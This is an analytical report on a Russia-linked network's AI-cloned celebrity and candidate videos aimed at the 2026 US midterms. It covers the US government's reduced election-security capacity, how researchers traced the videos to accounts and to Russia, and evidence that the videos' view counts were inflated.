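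The fact sheet's main example of censorship does not support the accusation that the Biden administration used the office against its opponents. The example is Twitter's removal of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, when Trump was president. The center's predecessor allegedly coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story. The fact sheet identifies that predecessor as the election threats executive, a post Trump's own administration had created. The example may still show officials getting too close to platforms' decisions about political speech, which is a fair concern under any president.

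The financial case for shrinking the center is weak. ODNI expected the cut to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the $700 million in savings it claimed for the whole reorganisation.

Critics worried most about lost capacity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on voting rights, argued in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (15 July 2026) that the cuts had left the federal government "underprepared" just as AI was making foreign operations harder to detect. It said that dividing the influence center's duties among other offices had fragmented the work. It also noted that China and Russia had targeted congressional races in 2024, which made the midterms an obvious target. It acknowledged that no evidence showed foreign governments had affected voting machines or vote counts in past elections. It also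 acknowledged that technology companies could make up for some of the lost capacity if they chose to.

Just Security's *What Just Happened?* went further and called the center the last government unit tracking state-sponsored interference in American elections and society. That overstated the center's role, because other officials continued the work. By September 2026 the intelligence agencies had concluded that the Kremlin had authorized a campaign against the midterms, which supports Gabbard's claim that they could detect one without the center. Critics had also questioned whether warnings would reach election officials and voters, and the agencies' conclusion does not resolve that concern.

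### Who could detect an operation, and who could announce it

Before the summer of 2026, Gabbard chose Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi, deputy head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, to share the role of election threats executive, which coordinates how agencies evaluate and publicise evidence of foreign meddling. The Record reported that the two officials told congressional aides ODNI would keep following the notification framework. Gabbard's spokesperson said the office had "an expansive team of professionals" on election security and was giving briefings comparable to those in earlier election years.

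Staff at the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, also had instructions to watch for foreign adversaries discussing the elections. The two organisations expected to revive their joint election security group, but its plans still had to go to Gabbard and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The government could therefore still collect and analyse intelligence on a Russian campaign, though with fewer specialists.

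Warner, who had not attended the aides' briefing, called it "pretty unsatisfying". He asked how a warning would reach local election officials now that the administration had "decimated" CISA. Reaching them was a problem again in October, when a briefing for election officials failed. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, was less critical of the administration. He doubted that foreign governments could swing a presidential election but said they could have "significant influence" in a congressional district or a state.

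Gabbard was also awkwardly placed to publicly attribute a campaign to Russia. She had accused the Obama administration of manufacturing its finding on Russian interference in the 2016 election, and was leading a re-examination of the 2020 election that included debunked claims of fraud. In January 2026 she was present when the FBI searched an election office in Georgia, and said the president had asked her to be there. Crawford defended her interest as part of watching for foreign adversaries. By October, Jay Clayton was director of national intelligence, which gave him the power to convene the group that decides on public warnings.

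Others could also warn the public, but with less authority or less evidence. State officials could call a video fake, as Raffensperger did before the federal agencies, but they have no intelligence services to trace it. Members of Congress could learn what the agencies had found but could not publish a classified report, which constrained Warner and Himes in October. Private researchers had no classified information to protect, and Antibot4Navalny's volunteers were the first to flag the celebrity videos.

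## The fake celebrity and candidate videos of September 2026

Matryoshka's first videos impersonating American celebrities for the midterms carried a CNN logo. Antibot4Navalny passed details of 16 of these clips to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site. *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (The Insider, 2026) is the fullest description of them. It names nine actors (Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Alyson Hannigan, Eric Roberts, Jeri Ryan, Ed Begley Jr., Lea Thompson and Melora Hardin) and mentions "multiple others". Meduza adds Robert De Niro and Cher, who were probably also in the first set, since its article links to the Russian version of the same report.

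Most of the clips followed the same script. The fake celebrity said they had "learned something" about the Democrats so disturbing that they could no longer vote for the party. They called Democrats criminals and paedophiles, then asked viewers to share the clip and not to support the party's candidates for the House and Senate. The supposed reasons included corruption, the exploitation of children, hormone therapy, hostility to family and religion, and support for "the Zelensky regime", a phrase typical of Russian state media. Lautman also lists immigration as a theme. The hashtags were #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and the second became the name of a supposed movement that later videos invited people to join.

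In the script, a disillusioned supporter turns against the Democrats, which suits the people the operators chose. De Niro and Cher are well-known critics of Trump, and viewers tend to assume that Hollywood actors vote Democratic. Other supporters might listen to a disillusioned one who calls Democrats criminals, whereas they would expect the accusation from a Republican politician.

The operators had used much of this material in Europe a few weeks earlier. According to Lautman, their videos about Sweden's election accused politicians of ties to paedophiles and financial criminals. Another set, about a German-Ukrainian drone programme announced on 3 September, urged viewers to pass the clips to family and friends "by any means". The operators kept the accusation and the closing appeal for the American campaign and added film stars.

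### When the first videos appeared

The Insider found at least eight posts on X from 11 and 12 September, each with two videos, which would account for all 16. Other sources suggest an earlier start. Lautman wrote on 16 September that researchers had identified the clips "over the past few weeks", and Meduza dates the first reports to early September.

The cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, had published a story about the videos by 12 September. *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate* (Greenfield, 2026), a hostile column dated that day, quotes the story's headline. If the posts of 11 September were the first, MS NOW had about a day to find the clips, check them and publish. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some clips were already online and the eight posts were a further round, since Matryoshka's accounts regularly repost each other's material. Meduza's date adds little evidence,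 because the report it links to gives no date before 11 September. The videos were certainly circulating by 11 September, but the evidence that they were circulating earlier is indirect.

### How the operators combined real footage with false sound

Shalev (2026) reports in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* that the operators cloned Parker's voice and laid the new speech over real pictures of her.

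A later batch shows the method more clearly, because the fact-checking site Lead Stories found the original recordings. On 18 September an account on X posted three videos with the New York Times logo in the upper right corner. Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Leonardo DiCaprio, Eric Braeden, Other Celebs* (2026) traces their opening shots to Cameo, a website where celebrities sell personal video greetings. A second account posted three more that day, and Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) traces those to Cameo as well. The two posts went up about 11 minutes apart, according to the times encoded in their X ID numbers.

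One example is the video of Eric Braeden, a soap opera actor. In the genuine greeting, he sits in a car, wearing a black shirt and glasses. The fake opens with the same shot, but a voice resembling his announces that he is joining "Leonardo DiCaprio's All Democrats Are Criminals campaign". DiCaprio then appears in a brown shirt, in footage from a July 2019 MTV interview with a CNN logo added by the makers. The viewer sees what looks like a CNN report inside what looks like a New York Times report. Two years earlier, Atanasova and colleagues had described this kind of layering in the network's forged graffiti. The CNN logo may mean that the makers took the shot from one of their own earlier fakes.

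Lead Stories found that videos of Annie Potts and Patrick Fabian had been faked in the same way, and found this again with Milano, Harris and Astin. The clothes in each fake match those in a greeting on the actor's Cameo page, and none of the actors mentions the campaign in the greetings. Milano has the same red glasses pushed up on her head in both videos. The voice imitating Harris also promotes a new Netflix project about the Democrats, but the Internet Movie Database lists no such title.

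After the opening shot, the makers cut to pictures of politicians or other borrowed clips. This probably saved them work, because a cloned voice can continue over other images, so the speaker's lips have to look plausible for only a few seconds.

Cameo greetings are convenient source material for these fakes. The actor looks straight into the camera and talks informally, as if to one person, and the recording supplies both picture and voice. Many greetings are on public pages, which may also explain why the forgers chose these actors. Greenfield mocked the choice of actors in the first set as "on the obscure side", except for Julia Roberts and Parker. In the second set, at least, the forgers seem to have used whoever sold greetings, though they needed another source for DiCaprio.

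Pro-Russian propagandists had exploited Cameo before, using a method that took more effort. The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda* describes a campaign that Microsoft exposed in 2023. Someone had apparently asked American actors to record a message pleading with a "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. The propagandists then doctored the recordings to look like appeals to Volodymyr Zelensky. Microsoft found seven of these videos. The actors had spoken the words themselves, without knowing their purpose, so the propagandists could use only what an actor was willing to say to a stranger. Voice cloning removes that limit and the need to order a recording.

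The six New York Times fakes use the same hashtag and message as the CNN set, so they probably have a common origin. This evidence is weaker than the account records behind the first 16, because news reports had publicised the hashtag by 18 September and anyone could have copied it.

### The Jamie Lee Curtis video

Another fake with the New York Times's branding showed the actress Jamie Lee Curtis with subtitles that made her appear to criticise Democratic policies on transgender rights, although she is a prominent supporter of those rights. As in the first set of videos, the speaker appeared to renounce her earlier views, and the forgers chose an issue to fit her. *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026) describes the video second-hand, from the newspaper's own reporting.

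Her publicist, Heidi Schaeffer, responded, "There is not a shred of truth in that." The post showed nearly 200,000 views on X in one day, although later reporting found that such counts were inflated.

Torres mentions subtitles but not a voice. The makers may have cloned Curtis's voice, as they apparently did with Parker's, or they may have put false captions on genuine footage and relied on people watching with the sound off. NV, which summarises the same New York Times article, calls that week's videos "apparently AI-generated" as a group, which does not establish whether this one was.

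Schaeffer's denial establishes that Curtis did not hold or express the view in the subtitles. It does not help identify who made the video, and neither does the statement from Braeden's publicist, Charles Sherman, who told Lead Stories that the claim about his client was "Totally false". For the other actors in the New York Times batch, the matching footage takes the place of a denial and is in one respect better evidence, because anyone can play the two recordings side by side.

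Real videos of two singers also circulated with fake captions suggesting that the Democrats had paid or promised each singer an enormous sum. Lead Stories' *FAKE Captions Added to Real New York Times Video* (2026) covers the Taylor Swift video, and Lead Stories' *FAKE Washington Post Captions Added to Real Vanity Fair Video* (2026) covers the Billie Eilish video. The claims resemble the fake E! News report about USAID and Ben Stiller, and the dates fit, since both fact-checks came out on 23 September. But different people could easily have invented similar payments, so these two videos should not be counted as Matryoshka's work without evidence about the accounts involved.

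### The videos about nine Senate candidates

In the week before 18 September, the network also released videos about individual Democratic candidates for the Senate, in two waves on X and Bluesky. Torres lists nine targets:

- Jon Ossoff in Georgia
- Sherrod Brown in Ohio
- Roy Cooper in North Carolina
- Troy Jackson in Maine
- Chris Pappas in New Hampshire
- Mary Peltola in Alaska
- Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan
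- James Talarico in Texas
- Joshua Turek in Iowa

NV gives the same nine states. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because both outlets were summarising The New York Times.

Some of the videos imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. According to NV, the videos made false or unsupported accusations about corruption, antisemitism, and gay and transgender rights. Graphika, a company that analyses online threats, published *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* on 21 September. The report treats the American and German videos as the work of one operation using fake accounts and manipulated media.

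The choice of races made political sense because control of the Senate was at stake in them. Democrats held the seats in Georgia, Michigan and New Hampshire, and Republicans held the other six. Ossoff was the only sitting senator among the nine candidates. Choosing these races took no special knowledge of American politics, since any newspaper's list of competitive seats would have been much the same.

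The operators seem to have combined celebrity and candidate videos from the start, although some news reports give the impression that a celebrity campaign came first. The Insider found attacks on individual candidates among the first 16 videos, including one that attributed a call for mass immigration to Cooper. Shalev reported on 17 September that the clips under the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals hashtag also named Ossoff and Talarico.

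The sources date the two waves differently. Torres places both in the week beginning Monday 14 September. NV says they appeared "over the past week", counting back from The New York Times's article of Friday 18 September, and that period could include the posts of 11 and 12 September. If it does, the first wave and the first 16 celebrity videos may be largely the same material described in two ways. NV's wording is less precise but probably closer to the original article, so it is safer not to count the waves as additional to the 16 videos.

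Jean Le Roux, a senior researcher at Graphika, saw the videos as a change of target. According to Torres, he said the American material emerged just after elections in Germany and Sweden. But the posts that The Insider found appeared a day or two before Sweden voted on 13 September, and Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania did not vote until 20 September. The network was evidently able to work on several countries at once, as it had been in August.

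### The fakes of Brandy Zadrozny

The operators also impersonated Brandy Zadrozny, an MS NOW journalist who had exposed their celebrity videos. By 17 September, according to Shalev, fake clips showed her appearing to retract her reporting. That was at most a few days after the story became widely known.

Matryoshka had already cloned reporters' voices earlier in the year for fake podcasts about the Epstein files. This time it used the technique to forge a retraction, which could easily mislead someone who had heard about the MS NOW story but not read it into thinking the channel had withdrawn it. The clips fit VIGINUM's view that the network mainly wants to discredit Western media and fact-checkers better than most of the celebrity videos do.

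Shalev thinks that operators who impersonate the people debunking them "expect to get caught and have decided it doesn't matter". This is a guess about motive, but a reasonable one, because the network has spent three years sending its own fakes to fact-checkers.

The evidence for the Zadrozny clips is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the campaign. Shalev writes a partisan newsletter, and in the same article he claims that the network's American operation had earlier "targeted the machinery that counts the vote". Two days later, NV reported that US officials had found no evidence that Russia was trying to compromise voting equipment. Shalev's report of the fakes is a far more modest claim and matches the network's known habits, so it is probably right, but it is weak evidence on its own.

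### What the celebrities asked viewers to do

News accounts gave three different versions of the message. MS NOW's subheading, as Greenfield quotes it, described Hollywood actors telling voters to "disavow the Democratic Party and vote Republican". Shalev wrote that Parker "tells Democrats not to vote in November", which sounds like a call to stay at home. Meduza described the celebrities telling Americans "not to vote for Democrats".

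Meduza's version has the best support. The Insider, which had information on all 16 of the first videos, reported that each ended by asking viewers not to support Democratic candidates. Lead Stories recorded that the text of the two posts from 18 September also told people "not to vote for Democrats in November". Greenfield wrote that none of the videos seemed to promote voting for Republicans. He was trying to belittle the story, so his account calls for caution, but on this point he agrees with The Insider, which took the campaign seriously. None of the lines these sources quote from the videos asks viewers to vote Republican.

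MS NOW's wording still fairly described who stood to gain, because in a race between two main parties, any vote the Democrat loses helps the Republican. A Democratic supporter who stays at home reduces the candidate's margin by one vote, while one who switches to the Republican reduces it by two. The operators may have deliberately asked for less than a switch, because a disillusioned Democrat is a more believable character than a sudden Republican convert. Asking for less would also suit an operation meant to depress turnout. However, the scripts do not show which reason the operators had in mind, or whether they considered the question at all.

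### The count from September into October

The figure of 16 comes from Antibot4Navalny's list and covers only the videos with the CNN logo. The Insider gave it on 14 September, Lautman repeated it on the 16th, and Shalev wrote "sixteen videos so far" on the 17th. It soon went out of date. If the shared hashtag is enough to include the six New York Times fakes that Lead Stories examined, they and the Curtis video bring the number of celebrity videos to at least 23. None of these seven can be among the 16, because they imitated a different news organisation.

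The count of 23 is a minimum because it leaves out the Zadrozny clips and any candidate videos without a celebrity, for which neither Torres nor NV gives a number. The true figure could well be several times higher, given how much the network had been producing in early 2025.

Both Lautman and Le Roux predicted an increase. Lautman expected Russian operations against the midterms to grow, especially in October, and to continue after election day. Torres quotes Le Roux as calling the September videos the "initial stages" of a campaign and saying of the operators, "I don't think they're going to stop". On 23 October, Meduza still described the celebrity videos as a current campaign that, as in September, used the logos of real news outlets and made false accusations against American politicians. It gave no new total, so it is hard to say whether Matryoshka posted more in October or received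 more attention.

Fake videos about the midterms changed in character in September 2026. MPR News reported that the later videos about Talarico and Brown misused the names and photographs of real people. Researchers attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516, so they do not count toward Matryoshka's total.

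## How researchers linked the videos to Russia

A fake video of Julia Roberts contains nothing that identifies its maker. To attribute it to Russia, researchers have to connect the video to the accounts that first posted it, those accounts to a known network, the network to the people who run it, and those people to the Russian state. Each step needs its own evidence, and a mistake at one undermines all the later ones. In September 2026 researchers had good evidence that the celebrity videos came from the Matryoshka network, but the public evidence about who runs it is much weaker.

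### From the videos to the accounts

Researchers start with the earliest copies of a fake, because people who share it later may not know where it came from. They then check the age, past posts and followers of the accounts that posted those copies to see whether the accounts look like they belong to real people.

Antibot4Navalny did this for the 16 clips with the CNN logo and gave The Insider links to the original posts. The Insider's *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), the Russian original of its report, came out on the evening of 12 September and dates the clips to the previous two days. Graphika found that "likely inauthentic or repurposed" accounts on X shared the American videos between 10 and 14 September. X has since suspended those accounts. So some of the material was online at least a day before the posts of 11 and 12 September.

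Within days of their fakes being exposed, the makers were using the exposure in new ones. Graphika found videos claiming that the Democrats were running "false-flag operations" to blame Russia for interfering in the midterms. Some cited Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW journalist, and Graphika's finding is stronger evidence than Shalev's newsletter that fakes of her existed. In one, with a Politico logo, she supposedly complains that "hysteria" about Russian interference is hurting the Democrats' approval rating. Another, with a CNN logo and Ed Begley Jr.'s name, claimed that Parker, Roberts and other actors were suing over the unauthorised use of their likenesses.

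### From the accounts to Matryoshka

Nazari and Smirnova found that Matryoshka's accounts often publish or amplify a single item and then go silent. This makes it harder to link a new video to the network by the simplest method, which is to find an account the network has used before. Researchers therefore have to consider several features together: which accounts repost the video, when it appears, what it looks like, whom it attacks, how its caption is worded and whom the caption tags.

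*An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), published on 4 September, a week before the American campaign, described that pattern in 269 posts that ISD had collected on X about Germany's state and local elections. The posts followed the network's usual format, with a one-sentence caption, tagged news organisations and a fake report. The network posted only from Monday to Friday, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Berlin time, and 61% of the posts appeared between 3 p.m. and 7 p.m.

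The German campaign also used celebrities. On 1 September the network launched #StopMerzToday, which urged people not to vote for the party of Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. The videos combined Cameo clips of Sarah Jessica Parker and Mike Tyson with cloned voices, the same method used later in the New York Times fakes. The fake Parker offered her used underwear to anyone who gave €100,000 to the campaign. About ten days later, the fake Parker appeared in the American videos, again promoting a hashtag campaign that urged people not to vote for a particular party.

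The network also reuses finished videos. ISD found the same manipulated Cameo clip of the actor James Marsters first with the hashtag #NoWeaponsforZelensky and later with #TimeToDivideGermany. A reused clip is stronger evidence of a link than a similar style, because an imitator can copy a style from a news report but is less likely to have the same edited file. Nobody has published such a match for the first 16 American clips.

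The timing of the posts gives mixed support for the link to Russia. The ID numbers of the four posts that Graphika links to show that they were published between 4:51 p.m. and 5:30 p.m. Berlin time on Monday 14 September, during the network's busiest hours. But The Insider dated some of the celebrity posts to Saturday 12 September. The operators may have worked that weekend to launch the American campaign, or reposts and time zones may have made the dates inexact. The posting hours would not show where the operators were, because late afternoon in Berlin is late morning in New York.

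Graphika's Jean Le Roux observed that the American content emerged as the German and Swedish votes ended, which is only loosely true. The dates in Graphika's write-up show the shift more clearly. Fake accounts pushed claims about German parties from 7 to 9 September, and other accounts began posting about the Democrats on 10 September. One team moving between jobs would produce that sequence, but two unrelated groups could too, so the timing is useful only in combination with the other evidence.

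Maristany de las Casas likewise considers all these signs most useful in combination, not as "standalone proof". Graphika had "high confidence" in its attribution, which it based on the characteristics of the posts and videos and how they spread. It attributed the German and American material together to two producers, Matryoshka and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. It traced only an article about Merz specifically to the foundation, so its finding is best read as attributing the celebrity videos to Matryoshka.

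### How independent were the findings?

Antibot4Navalny, Darren Linvill of Clemson and Graphika all pointed to the same network, but these were not three separate discoveries. Shalev writes that Antibot4Navalny spotted the operation first and that Linvill then "took it apart", but doesn't describe what Linvill examined or found. According to Fecher and colleagues, Clemson's earlier study of the network on Bluesky also began with help from Antibot4Navalny and another volunteer group, dTeam. Linvill was probably starting from the volunteers' leads, though he could still have caught an error in their work.

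The Insider took the links it received as confirmation that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka. It withheld the links to avoid spreading the fakes, which is reasonable but prevents readers from repeating the check. Antibot4Navalny's members are also anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge their training or motives. But the group has a long record, and professional researchers with their own data have repeatedly agreed with it.

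Graphika's work is the best check on the volunteers' findings. It covered more than the 16 clips, gave its own dates and linked to some of the posts. However, Graphika published on 21 September, after the hashtag and the attribution were already in the news, and it compared the videos with a network that others had defined.

The European research also overlaps. DW, the German broadcaster, identified more than 180 fake posts about the German elections using Antibot4Navalny's archive. It quoted Julia Smirnova of CeMAS, a Berlin research centre, who also co-wrote the report on Sweden and *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026), so the three sources are not fully independent. But CeMAS also did its own monitoring, and documented 141 different videos about the German elections between 30 June and 28 August. ISD's analysts, working from their own collection, found the same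 weekday schedule that DW saw in Antibot4Navalny's archive. Several groups can therefore recognise the network's work, even if they share leads.

### Who runs Matryoshka?

The leading suspect is the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a New York Times reprint, reports that Clemson's researchers linked the company to a wave of hijacked Bluesky accounts in May 2026 and attributed that campaign to Matryoshka. The victims included professors, journalists and a Hollywood filmmaker. The company did not respond to the newspaper. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) reports that Linvill had personally tracked "a couple of hundred" of the accounts. Neither outlet explains what led Clemson to the company.

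Smirnova and Meyer give the fullest public account of the evidence and call the connection presumed. Part of the evidence is that Matryoshka's tactics and the channels that spread its fakes overlap with those of Doppelgänger. The rest comes from leaked documents. A Telegram channel that distributes Matryoshka's material appears in a leaked presentation by an organisation called Center S. Center S also appears in separate documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, in connection with disinformation work for Russia's presidential administration.

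Both parts have another possible explanation. VIGINUM suspected in 2024 that someone was paying Telegram channels to post the fakes, and CheckFirst describes "hired amplification networks" on X. If distribution is for sale, two operations run by different people could use the same channels because they hired the same supplier. To show that the Social Design Agency makes the videos, researchers would need more direct evidence of production, such as an internal order for a particular clip, a payment record, or a draft. No such document about the 2026 celebrity videos is public.

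DW reports that Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian disinformation from public sources, found technical and content links between Storm-1516 and fake media campaigns similar to Matryoshka's. This is a rival lead because Storm-1516 appears linked to military intelligence, while the Social Design Agency works for the presidential administration. Graphika's pairing of Matryoshka with the Foundation to Battle Injustice also suggests a connection to Storm-1516. Media Forensics Hub's *Creative Inquiry* page summarises a 2024 study that tied the foundation closely to Storm-1516. The Clemson team argued that the two behaved too similarly for chance or shared aims to explain. The leads may be compatible if Russian agencies share contractors or pass material between them, but that is a guess.

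### From the operators to the Russian state

If the Social Design Agency does run Matryoshka, the campaign has a strong connection to the Russian state. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (updated in May 2026) describes the company as "tasked and funded directly by the Russian state". Britain sanctioned the company in October 2024 for campaigns on behalf of the Russian presidential administration, and in May 2026 it sanctioned 49 of the company's employees, including writers, translators and video makers. The United States and the European Union have also sanctioned the company. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), Lund University's Psychological Defence Research Institute used leaked documents to assess the company's capabilities and named it as one of the main actors behind Doppelgänger.

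The British document does not mention Matryoshka, though. It ties the Social Design Agency to Doppelgänger and lists Storm-1516 under a different organisation, a Moscow think tank with links to the intelligence services. The sanctions are good evidence of whom the agency works for, but they are not evidence that it made the celebrity videos. The document notes that some of its analysis comes from open sources, so governments and private researchers may in places be relying on each other.

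Other European authorities have been cautious about attributing the network itself to Russia. VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service call it pro-Russian. Germany's domestic intelligence service warned about it before the state elections, but in September ISD was still urging the German services to start a formal attribution, as they had done for Storm-1516. DW wrote in August that there was "no definitive link to the Russian state". Two days later it updated the article to clarify the attribution and include a slightly revised statement from Smirnova, who judged it very highly probable that the campaign was Russian and likely that private companies were running it for the state.

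Private researchers use labels that are less precise than they sound. Graphika and Recorded Future (2024) say "Russia-aligned", ISD says "aligned with the Kremlin", and CheckFirst says "Kremlin-linked". An aligned operation serves a government's interests, but that government may not have ordered it. MS NOW made a stronger claim in a subheading, calling the network "Kremlin-backed". That may well be true, and US intelligence agencies concluded in secret that the Kremlin had authorised a campaign, but the public evidence better supports the weaker wording.

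Without a link to the Social Design Agency, the public case for state control depends on clues about language and motive. ISD found a Spanish post that abbreviated Germany's Free Democratic Party, the FDP, as "SvDP", which makes sense only if the text had passed through Russian. This suggests that Russian speakers were involved, but many Russian speakers have no connection to the government. The choice of targets is a more specific clue. In Germany the network attacked five parties and spared the far-right AfD and the left-wing populist BSW, both of which want to end EU sanctions on Russia. That choice and the network's years of attacks on Ukraine fit the Kremlin's interests well, but they do not show that anyone in the Kremlin approved individual videos, such as the one of Sarah Jessica Parker.

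### Could anyone have made the clips?

In his FrontPage Magazine column, Greenfield acknowledged that the videos might have come from Russia but argued that they could "just as easily" have come from "some teenager's overpowered gaming PC". He is right about the technology. Voice cloning is cheap, the footage was on public websites, and Matryoshka had been relying on free consumer tools, so the quality of the clips is not evidence of a state sponsor.

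Antibot4Navalny and Graphika relied on who posted the videos and how, which Greenfield's objection does not address. A teenager with a fast computer could make a fake video of Julia Roberts, but would also need a supply of disposable accounts that behaved like Matryoshka's. "Just as easily" implies that the two explanations are equally likely, but only the Russian one accounts for the posts.

The objection is stronger if the teenager is a copycat. Researchers have been publishing descriptions of Matryoshka's methods since 2024, and ISD's account of the fake Parker video was online a week before the American clips. An imitator could copy those methods and perhaps hire the same amplifiers. This is a real possibility for isolated videos, especially the New York Times fakes of 18 September, which appeared after the hashtag had become news. It is much less plausible for the first wave, because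 the copycat would have had to reproduce the accounts' behaviour well enough to fool both Antibot4Navalny and Graphika, in the same week that the real network was finishing its German work, and for no obvious reward.

The published evidence that the Social Design Agency made the videos is weaker than the evidence that Matryoshka posted them. It consists of shared methods, shared distributors and one Telegram channel in a leaked presentation, so it is still reasonable to doubt whether the company made them.

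## How many people saw the videos and what the platforms did

Far fewer people saw the celebrity videos than the view counts on X suggest. Bots pushed some Matryoshka posts to 200,000 views within an hour, but almost nobody liked or shared them. The real audience for a single post was a few thousand people, according to one estimate.

### What a view count on X measures

The view count under a post on X goes up when the post appears on a logged-in user's screen, in a feed, in search results or on someone's profile. The user doesn't have to play the video, and one person who sees the post twice can add two views. So the count is higher than the number of people who watched, even without bots.

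A bot adds a view by loading the post. Outsiders find fake views harder to detect than fake reposts because views, unlike reposts, don't publicly show the account behind them, so outsiders can't check whether that account looks real.

Companies also sell fake engagement in bulk. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, bought some for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) to test how well platforms detect and remove it. The criteria included the price and how much of the order arrived at first. Outsiders can't distinguish bought views from those generated by an operator's own bots, and it is not publicly known which Matryoshka used.

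### 200,000 views in an hour

According to Meduza, a Bloomberg investigation published on 16 October found that posts by Russian bots collected tens or hundreds of thousands of views, and that fake engagement had inflated these figures. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

Detecting this pattern requires recording the count repeatedly, because a single check shows only the total. Antibot4Navalny may have made the observation. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, notes that the Indian outlet Moneycontrol credited the group's researchers with it. Meduza does not say how many posts Bloomberg examined, so its summary is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

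A post that real people are sharing can gain 200,000 views in an hour, but its growth then slows over hours or days as more people open the app and see it. A count that climbs that fast and then stops abruptly looks more like a purchase of a fixed number of views. In August, the fake videos about Sweden's election had between 133,000 and 211,000 views each, so the highest count was also close to 200,000. The network apparently did not always buy views. In 2024, one of its forged graffiti images had only 720 views after eight days.

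The fake video in which Jamie Lee Curtis appears to attack the Democrats' policies had nearly 200,000 views after one day. Bloomberg's pattern would produce that total if almost all the views arrived in the first hour. If the viewers had been real and only one in a thousand had liked the post, it would have had about 200 likes. The most popular celebrity posts of the previous week had drawn a few dozen interactions of all kinds. The daily total alone can't prove that bots supplied the views, but it is poor evidence that 200,000 people saw the video.

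Mother Jones estimated that one post had probably reached only a few thousand X users, according to The Stochastic Parrot. If the post reached 4,000 users and showed 200,000 views, that would be 50 views for every real user. Mother Jones's estimate comes second-hand through an automated site, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

The network had faked engagement more clumsily on other platforms. In the second quarter of 2025, ISD found TikTok videos with ten times more likes than views, Odessa Journal reported. Someone had evidently boosted only the likes. On Bluesky, the network's posts averaged less than one like each.

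### Why inflate the views?

The operators might want to impress the people who pay them, to get X's software to recommend the clips to real users, or to convince journalists that the clips are worth covering.

No published evidence supports the idea that the operators used fake views to get platforms to recommend the videos. The motive is plausible, since platforms promote posts that seem popular. But if the tactic had worked, real views should have followed the fake ones, and the flat line suggests that they didn't.

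Documentary evidence about paymasters exists for a different operation, Doppelgänger. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) draws on hacked correspondence between the Social Design Agency, which runs the operation, and Russia's Presidential Administration. The agency kept a folder intended for the administration, called "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It included American reposts of a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a yacht. JD Vance, then a senator, had alluded to the story on a podcast in December 2023, and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had reposted it.

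The agency also filed attempts to debunk the yacht story, so it seems to have considered a debunk a result worth reporting. The folder contained reports on Stars of David that the network had painted on buildings in Paris and on a fake video threatening visitors to the Olympics. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes, which would give it a reason to collect anything that looked like success.

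These files show a contractor sending its client evidence of publicity, which makes it more believable that a similar team would want impressive numbers. They don't show the contractor sending inflated view counts, and its connection to Matryoshka is only presumed.

Matryoshka's operators seem to want press coverage, since they send their fakes straight to journalists and fact-checkers. Russian news outlets also cite the fabricated posts, according to The Star. A high view count would help interest both groups by making an obscure clip look like something people are already talking about.

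It seems to have worked with the Curtis video. The New York Times wrote about the clip in September, and a summary of its article repeated the figure of nearly 200,000 views. Bloomberg published its findings four weeks later. None of this proves what the operators intended, and they may well want coverage because it pleases the people who pay them.

### "Dozens of interactions"

FrontPage columnist Daniel Greenfield dismissed the campaign mainly because its posts got little engagement. "Dozens of interactions. Dozens," he wrote on 12 September. He took the figure from MS NOW, which had reported that the campaign had not gone viral and that its most popular posts had only dozens of interactions.

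He was right about this. A month later, Bloomberg found that the posts had drawn almost no likes or reposts, which fits his figure much better than it fits the view counts. People can watch a video without liking or reposting it, but a post that 200,000 people had really watched would normally have more than a few dozen interactions.

Lisa Kaplan of Alethea has answered this kind of objection, though she was discussing Doppelgänger. The Ukrainian news site Internetua summarised her comments from a New York Times article of 16 October. She acknowledged that none of the fake posts had many views or interactions. But she thought the number of posts and the comments beneath them suggested that the messages had probably reached an audience. She also argued that Russia and other hostile governments would not keep running such campaigns if they did not consider them effective.

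The campaign's persistence is weak evidence that it works, because a government can keep paying for something that doesn't work if it relies on the contractor to report the results. The Social Design Agency's folder looks like that kind of reporting. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), Renée DiResta, a researcher who helped run a project on false claims about the 2020 election, similarly argues that proof of an operation's effort is not proof of its impact.

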